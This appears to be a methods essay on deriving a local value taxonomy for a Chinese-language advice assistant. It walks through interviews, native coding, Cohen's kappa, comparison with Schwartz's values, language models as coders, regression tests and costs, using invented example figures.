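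This comparison is large and useful, but it takes its categories from the 2025 list, with its English labels. It can show that Claude expresses a listed value more often in Hindi than in Dutch, but not that Hindi replies reflect a value missing from the list, for the same reason that tests of equivalence cannot find a category missing from a questionnaire.

No study since mid-2025 appears to have repeated a full derivation (extracting, naming and grouping values from model text) in a language other than English. Ye and colleagues list the restriction to English as a limitation and plan to extend the work beyond it. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) comes near. It presents dilemmas about Chinese social values that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, generated in Chinese before they were translated into other languages, which reverses the usual direction. But its purpose is to measure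 and change how far models agree with given values, not to derive new ones.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) extends its method to text in other languages, noting that most value theories and datasets are in English and have a Western orientation. It also applies the method to Buddhist ethics, for which no standard list of values exists, and derives items such as mindfulness, non-attachment, karma and impermanence from posts on a Reddit forum about Buddhism. Because the posts come from a community of practitioners, the result is closer to an emic list than anything derived from a chatbot. But a forum where people mostly write in English represents a particular kind of Buddhist, and karma and impermanence are beliefs about how the world works rather than values. The corresponding values might be acting well for the sake of future consequences and not clinging to possessions, and practitioners would be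 the right people to ask.

Running one of these methods on a model's Korean or Igbo replies may also uncover few local categories. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude's replies to the same prompts in six languages. The replies varied in length and vocabulary, but they seldom mentioned rituals, institutions or ways of speaking particular to a culture, and they read like translations of English templates. If this holds more widely, even a perfect extractor would find mostly the English categories, because the local distinctions are not in the text. A local list would then have to start from what people in the community write and say, and the model's replies would be scored against it afterwards.

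## Building a combined taxonomy for one language community, step by step

The procedure below builds a list of values for one language community and combines it with Schwartz's ten. The example is a Chinese-language assistant that gives advice about family and work. Its categories and figures are invented. Nobody appears to have carried out the whole procedure on a language model, but researchers have tried several of its steps, and the rest come from psychology.

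| Step | On language models | In psychology |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the community and the use | Rare; most studies fix only a language | Routine |
| 2. Collect speakers' descriptions of good and bad advice | Apparently not yet, for values | South African interviews about personality |
| 3. Collect replies in the language | Common | Does not apply |
| 4. Have native coders group replies under local terms | Models did the grouping and people checked it | Chinese and South African inventories |
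| 5. Measure agreement between coders | Common for imported categories | Routine |
| 6. Code the same replies with Schwartz's values | Common, usually with a model as coder | Local and imported questionnaires given together |
| 7. Test whether local categories add anything | Tried for lists derived from models | The 2001 studies in China and Hawaii |
| 8. Repeat in another language | Tried with lists that began in English | Translations of the Chinese inventory |

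### Fixing the community and the use

"Chinese speakers" is too broad a community. A retired teacher in Taipei, a factory worker from Sichuan and a student in Kuala Lumpur may all write to the assistant in Chinese and disagree about what a son owes his parents. The builder chooses adults who grew up in mainland China and now work in its cities, so the list will not cover the teacher or the student. The list is meant for advice about relatives, colleagues and bosses.

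Before seeing any data, the builder should also choose the outcome that the categories have to predict. Otherwise it is easy to pick an outcome that a favourite category predicts well. In this example, the outcome is native raters' approval of each reply. One group of people describes advice, a second codes replies and a third rates them. If the same people did all three, a category could predict approval only because its inventors like replies that contain it.

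### Collecting descriptions of good and bad advice

The builder interviews 40 people of different ages, regions and levels of schooling. Each person describes advice that helped them and advice that made things worse, and explains what was wrong with the harmful advice. Complaints are especially useful for the same reason that the South African question about a disliked teacher was useful.

When people run out of examples, the interviewer can show them a scene. *APRiL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,196 scenes in Chinese for testing models' understanding of social situations. In one, an account manager asks a colleague, Wang Lei, to introduce him to someone at a client company. Wang Lei usually answers quickly, but this time he takes half a day, mentions staff changes at the client, and sends a link to its official application form. In another, a mother presses her 29-year-old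 daughter to accept a match and reminds her how much her parents have done for her. The interviewer asks what a good friend would advise and avoids words such as *face* or *renqing* unless the interviewee uses them first.

These scenes work better as prompts than as a source of categories. The researchers wrote 560 outlines, GPT-5.5 expanded them, and eight native speakers with graduate-level education reviewed and corrected the results. The researchers also supplied the six headings, such as "social norms" and "supportive interaction", drawing on expert guidance and earlier work.

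Interviews have to come before participants or interviewers see Schwartz's list of values. Someone who has just rated "social order" and "honouring parents" will probably describe advice in those terms. Interviewers who have seen the list are likely to ask follow-up questions about the values they expect to hear.

Ready-made local lists cause a similar problem. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) tests models on 12 "Chinese Social Values", including prosperity, patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, with dilemmas that GPT-4o-mini helped to write. The values are the 12 "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party announced in 2012. They are values that a state wants to encourage, and few people would use the rule of law to explain a family quarrel. The builder can compare the list with the interviews afterwards.

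The builder can stop interviewing when, say, ten people in a row give no new kind of reason. The builder keeps every description in the speaker's own words.

### Collecting replies in Chinese

The builder turns the interviews into 40 situations and puts each to ten models in Chinese, which gives 400 replies. Asking in English and telling the model to answer as a native Chinese speaker would save effort. Won and Hu (2026) tested this shortcut in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, using eight models and 600 questions about relationships, family, friends and work. In one condition, the models received and answered each question in one of 12 languages, including Chinese. In the other, they answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

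The two methods produced different advice. When choosing between three kinds of action, the models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in ordinary English, 32.3% when answering in English as "natives", and 28.8% in the other languages, so the persona closed only about a third of the gap. The persona's written advice used more friendly and sociable words but was less attentive to the other person's feelings and gave less practical help. Won and Hu point out that their results are not evidence about real communities, because nobody checked which version is closer to what speakers would advise.

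Their questions came from an English-language forum, and they translated all the replies into English before scoring them. Both choices make sense for comparing 13 languages, but someone building a Chinese list should avoid them. The forum's users may never have asked how to refuse a match that an aunt arranged, and a translator may translate several Chinese terms as "respect".

The builder should collect the advice a model actually gives, because its analysis of a situation can be much better than its reply. In one of Lan and colleagues' scenes, a former roommate asks whether to quit his job and study abroad, and claims to be asking for a friend. GPT-5.1 scored 100 for its analysis, which identified that he probably meant himself. It scored 0 for its reply, which teased him about this and exposed the pretense he had chosen.

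### Native coders and local definitions

Two native speakers who took no part in the interviews now sort the descriptions into groups, first separately and then together. They name each group with a term that the interviewees used and write a definition that someone else could apply to a reply. Part of their list might look like this:

| Local term | The advice counts if it... | It does not count if it... |
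|---|---|---|
| *huán rénqíng*, repaying a favour | gives past help as a reason to act now | helps a relative only because he is in need |
| *miànzi*, face | protects someone's standing in front of others | only uses polite phrases |
| *fēncun*, knowing how far to go | limits a request or criticism to what the relationship can bear | refuses only for the user's own comfort |
| *tǐliàng*, making allowances | takes another person's difficulties into account | excuses harm to the user |
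| *géjú*, breadth of mind | puts long-term aims above a small slight | only tells the user to calm down |

The last column matters most when a familiar English label is close in meaning. Huang and colleagues found that the value "healthy boundaries" appears disproportionately often when people ask Claude for relationship advice. A model that named values in English might well use this label for advice not to ask Wang Lei again. But a boundary usually protects the person who sets it, while *fēncun* here protects Wang Lei from having to refuse twice.

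The coders then mark each category as present or absent in each of the 400 replies without seeing each other's codes. A reply can have several categories or none.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two coders make these decisions about repaying a favour:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 60 | 28 |
| Coder A: absent | 20 | 292 |

They agree on 352 of the 400 replies, or 88%. This sounds excellent, but most replies have nothing to do with favours, so two people who marked replies at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

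kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coder A marks 22% of the replies as present and coder B 20%. By chance, both would mark 0.22 × 0.20 = 4.4% as present and 0.78 × 0.80 = 62.4% as absent, so chance agreement is 66.8%. Their observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.64, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With 400 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.73. Many researchers want a kappa of at least 0.60, but that threshold is only a convention.

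Raw agreement can be much lower for the same kappa. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had two people label 1,000 short Russian texts, each with one of Schwartz's ten values. The two agreed on 62.4% of the texts. Kappa was still 0.58, because with ten values in roughly equal use they would agree by chance on only about 10%.

Rare categories cause the opposite problem. If each coder finds *géjú* in eight of the 400 replies, but only four of those replies are the same, the coders agree 98% of the time, yet kappa is only 0.49. That kappa depends on the 12 replies that at least one coder marked, so the builder should look for more replies that may contain *géjú* before judging the category.

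When kappa is low, the coders discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definition. They then have to code new replies, because agreement on replies they have already discussed mostly shows that they remember the discussion.

### Adding Schwartz's values as a second coding

Two other native speakers score the same replies on Schwartz's ten values without seeing the local codes. They use his list of items as well as his definitions, because the definitions alone do not make clear that he puts returning favours under security.

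*Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a five-point scale for this kind of scoring. A text gets 1 if it opposes the value, 2 if the value is absent, 3 if it mentions the value without giving it any importance, and 4 or 5 if the value helps to shape the text. This scale puts absence next to opposition, so advice about overtime that never mentions tradition scores only one point higher than advice that opposes tradition. It is safer to use 0 for absence, negative scores for opposition and positive scores for support.

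To describe a model's general priorities, the builder also needs a separate code for "no evidence". *Value Faces* (2026), which uses models to rate people's values from their conversations, includes one. *AI and My Values* (2026) compares scores that a model inferred from people's chats with their own survey answers. On a six-point scale, 30% matched exactly and 64% were within one point, compared with about 17% and 44% for random answers. The model did worse on values that had never come up in the chats.

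Schwartz's values have to be coded as carefully as the local categories. If two trained people score the local categories and one hurried person scores Schwartz's values, the extra error in the Schwartz scores will make the local categories look new.

### Using models as coders

Coding 400 replies by hand takes weeks, so most builders will want a language model to do some of it. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this. It used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and family problems. Six experts in anthropology, economics and investment read the interviews and chose the three most prominent Schwartz values in each by majority vote. Four open-weight models did the same task with several prompts.

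Qwen3, the best model, came close to the experts in finding the right three values but not in ranking them:

| | Overlap in the three values (F1) | Overlap that gives more weight to the top ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Individual experts against the others | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Three values picked at random | about 30 | not calculated |

Two people who each pick three of ten values at random share 0.9 of them on average, or 30%. This figure is not from the study. Qwen3 shared about 1.7 of three values with the experts' joint list.

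This is a good result for a difficult task, but the experts are a weak standard for comparison because their agreement with each other was only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders. Qwen3's answers to different prompts agreed more, at 0.548, but a model can be more consistent with itself than experts are with each other without being more accurate. With only 12 interviews, the averages are also imprecise.

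For local categories, the poor rankings suggest that a model coder should mark whether each category is present but not judge which one matters most. The good overlap does not carry over to a local list, because Schwartz's theory appears in thousands of publications that are probably in the models' training data, while the builder's definition of *fēncun* is a few weeks old. The experts and models also worked from English translations of the interviews, so the study did not test whether a model recognises distinctions in the Chinese wording.

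All four models also assigned security much more often than the experts did. This would be particularly harmful here because if a model coder marks security whenever a reply mentions a debt to an uncle, the repayment category will correlate strongly with security and look like a duplicate. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts missed, but a shared tendency from similar training data seems at least as likely.

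Models also assign too many texts to other imported categories. In the Russian study, 20 models ranked the right value first for 68% of the texts and in their top three for 89%. They put 29.5% of the texts about universalism under benevolence, but only 2.9% of the texts about benevolence under universalism. A model coder could therefore label a reply about fair hiring as one about kindness. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the study used only texts on which two other models had already agreed, about a third of those both had labelled.

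Models' judgments about values need to be checked against people even when the models agree. *Value Faces* reports that 12 models largely agreed on the order of people's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), all five models that labelled a survey question about the importance of friends assigned it to both stimulation and conformity. The paper treats such unanimity as a sign of the highest confidence, although Schwartz himself counts true friendship as benevolence.

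Checks in which people only approve a model's labels also give flattering results. Ye and colleagues cite one in which three annotators unanimously accepted 91% of the values Kaleido generated. In the Russian study, agreement depended heavily on the criterion. At least one of the two people independently chose the models' label for 95% of the texts, but both did for only 61%.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Lan and colleagues, whose model judges checked replies against written criteria for each scene, such as whether a reply pushes the request back to Wang Lei. Four judges' scores for replies correlated with human ratings at between 0.77 and 0.87. For analyses of the scenes, the correlations varied far more, from 0.18 for DeepSeek to 0.87 for Gemini. Yet Gemini's average scores for these analyses differed from the human ones by about 30 points out of 100, so a judge can rank answers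 well and still score them inaccurately.

Models seem to code better when the criterion describes something a reply does, which is another reason to write definitions with examples and exclusions. The builder can then have a model code some replies that the native coders have already coded, and calculate kappa between the model and the coders for each category. If the native coders reach 0.64 with each other on repaying a favour and the model reaches 0.60 with them, the model can code the next 10,000 replies for that category. If it reaches only 0.25 on *fēncun*, people have to keep coding that category.

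### Testing the local categories on 400 replies

Five native raters who have seen neither list now rate their approval of each reply, and the builder averages the ratings. Regressing these averages on the ten Schwartz scores gives an R² of 0.30. Adding the scores for face and renqing (here only the repayment of favours) raises R² to 0.38. The increase of 0.08 is the incremental validity of the two local categories.

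An F test compares this gain, per added predictor, with the variation that remains unexplained:

F = ((0.38 − 0.30) / 2) / ((1 − 0.38) / (400 − 12 − 1)) = 0.04 / 0.0016 ≈ 25

In F(2, 387) ≈ 25, 2 is the number of predictors added, and 387 is the number of replies minus 13, for the 12 predictors and the average that were estimated. If the local categories did not improve prediction, F would be around 1, and a value of 25 or more would occur less than once in a million tests.

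But the 400 replies came from only ten models, 40 from each. A model has habits, such as always recommending an honest talk, so two of its replies resemble each other more than replies from different models do. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of variation that lies between models. If it is 0.1, the design effect, which shows how much the clustering inflates the uncertainty, is

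design effect = 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9

The 400 replies are then worth about 400 / 4.9 ≈ 82 independent ones. Using 82 in the F test reduces the residual degrees of freedom from 387 to 69, and F falls to about 4.5. A value this high would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time, but the evidence is now modest. If the intraclass correlation were 0.15, F would be about 2.9, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

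More replies from the same models hardly help, as the table shows for an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and the same R² values:

| Design | Replies | Design effect | Effective sample | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models, 40 replies each | 400 | 4.9 | 82 | 4.5 |
| 10 models, 80 replies each | 800 | 8.9 | 90 | 5.0 |
| 20 models, 20 replies each | 400 | 2.9 | 138 | 8.1 |
| 40 models, 10 replies each | 400 | 1.9 | 211 | 12.7 |

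With the same assumed correlation of 0.1, the effective sample from ten models cannot exceed 100, however many replies they write. Ye and colleagues' 693 subjects, which came from 33 models, would count as about 231 independent subjects. Several versions of one company's model also count for less than the same number of unrelated models.

The correction is rough. It is exact for an average but usually too severe for a regression, because scores for repaying a favour vary widely among replies from the same model. But it does not account for the similarity among replies to the same situation, which arises because all ten models answered the same 40 situations. A multilevel regression is better than either F test because it estimates both kinds of similarity from the data. Leaving out one model at a time is another simple check. If the gain disappears without one particular model, it reflects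 that model's style.

The builder should also include the length of each reply as a predictor. In Lan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 scored highest at first, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest once the researchers deducted points for replies longer than the scene. If replies that protect someone's face are also shorter, raters may be rewarding brevity rather than face-saving.

An increase of 0.08 is also low by Sheppard and colleagues' thresholds. It also matters whether raters approve or disapprove of what each category describes. Younger raters may disapprove of advice to call in favours, and the category would still improve the prediction. It is worth keeping because it marks a distinction that raters care about, but it would be wrong to report repaying favours as something they all want from the assistant.

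### Trying the categories in another language

Repeating the work in Korean can show whether a category depends on Chinese wording or also applies elsewhere. In a small-scale version, a bilingual writer translates 50 coded replies into plain Korean, and two Korean coders apply the translated definitions. If they find repayment of favours in mostly the same replies as the original coders did, the category describes what the advice recommends and not just how Chinese speakers phrase it.

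This does not show that Koreans would make the same distinction themselves, because the builder gave it to the coders. To find that out, the builder needs new interviews in Korean. Korean speakers might group repaying a favour with loyalty to old friends under *uiri*, a word for the obligations between people who have a bond. The derived etic, the part the two languages share, would be something like "past help as a reason to act now".

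To learn where a model's use of the category comes from, the builder can adapt the design of Hu and colleagues, which crossed the developer's country with the language of the prompt, by including several developers from each country. If every model mentions past favours more often in Chinese, the language of the prompt probably matters. If Chinese models mention them more often than other models in both languages, their training is the more likely cause.

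### Signs that a category has failed

| Problem | Example | Sign | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one coder uses it | *géjú*, breadth of mind | Kappa stays low after a new definition and new replies | Drop |
| It restates benevolence | *tǐliàng*, making allowances | It nearly always appears with benevolence, and R² does not rise | Merge |
| It follows wording | *kèqi*, being polite | It disappears when someone rewrites the reply plainly without changing the advice | Drop as a value |
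| It stereotypes the community | *tīnghuà*, obeying one's parents | It is common in replies but rare in interviews, and raters dislike it | Drop from the community's list |

Before dropping *géjú*, the builder should find out who the one coder is. If she works in sales and the other coder is a teacher, the word may belong to business talk. A second coder from business would then show whether it can be coded reliably. If it can, it is worth keeping for workplace advice.

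Merging *tǐliàng* (making allowances) into benevolence loses little as long as the builder keeps the original codes. The test should first cover cases where the two might differ, such as a pair of requests that are identical except that a colleague is exhausted in one and merely careless in the other. Comparing the models' advice on each would show whether it separates *tǐliàng* from general kindness.

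Stereotypes are the hardest to judge because a category may offend some members of a community and describe others well. If older interviewees say that children should obey and younger ones object, the value is real but disputed, and the builder should keep it and report the groups separately. If hardly any interviewees mention obedience but the models recommend it whenever the prompt mentions China, the category reflects the models' behavior. The builder can then keep it in the coding scheme as a sign of bad advice but leave it off the list of values.

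A category can be useful even if it is rare in the replies. Suppose *fēncun* comes up in half the interviews but in only 12 of the 400 replies. That is too few for the regression to show that the category adds anything, but dropping it would hide the most useful result, which is that speakers think good advice respects how far a relationship can stretch and the models rarely offer such advice. In Lan and colleagues' tests, several models accepted Wang Lei's link and then immediately asked him for help again.

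### Costs, and when an imported list is enough

Most of the cost is people's time, and generating the replies costs very little by comparison. The 40 interviews take 220 hours, at an hour and a half each plus four hours each for transcribing and sorting. If two people each need three minutes per reply for the local codes and five for the Schwartz scores, the 400 replies take another 107 hours. Five raters at two minutes per reply add 67 hours. The total is almost 400 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person, and a full second language would take nearly as long again.

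A pilot can show whether a combined taxonomy is worth building. The builder interviews 15 people, which takes about 80 hours, and has two native speakers sort the complaints about bad advice under Schwartz's values, with an extra option for "none of these gives the reason". If only three of 100 complaints fall under that option, for three unrelated reasons, Schwartz's list is probably enough. If 20 do, and a dozen of them concern debts or favours, it is worth adding a local category for those and leaving the list otherwise unchanged.

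An imported list is also enough when the question is broad. If a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant recommends caution more often than the old one, it can compare their scores for security and stimulation. A score for repaying favours would not change the answer. Someone comparing 20 languages needs common categories and can seldom afford 20 sets of interviews.

If no native speakers are available for interviews or coding, the builder should use the imported list and label it as imported. A model could quickly write a plausible set of Chinese categories, but the builder would not know which ones Chinese speakers would reject.
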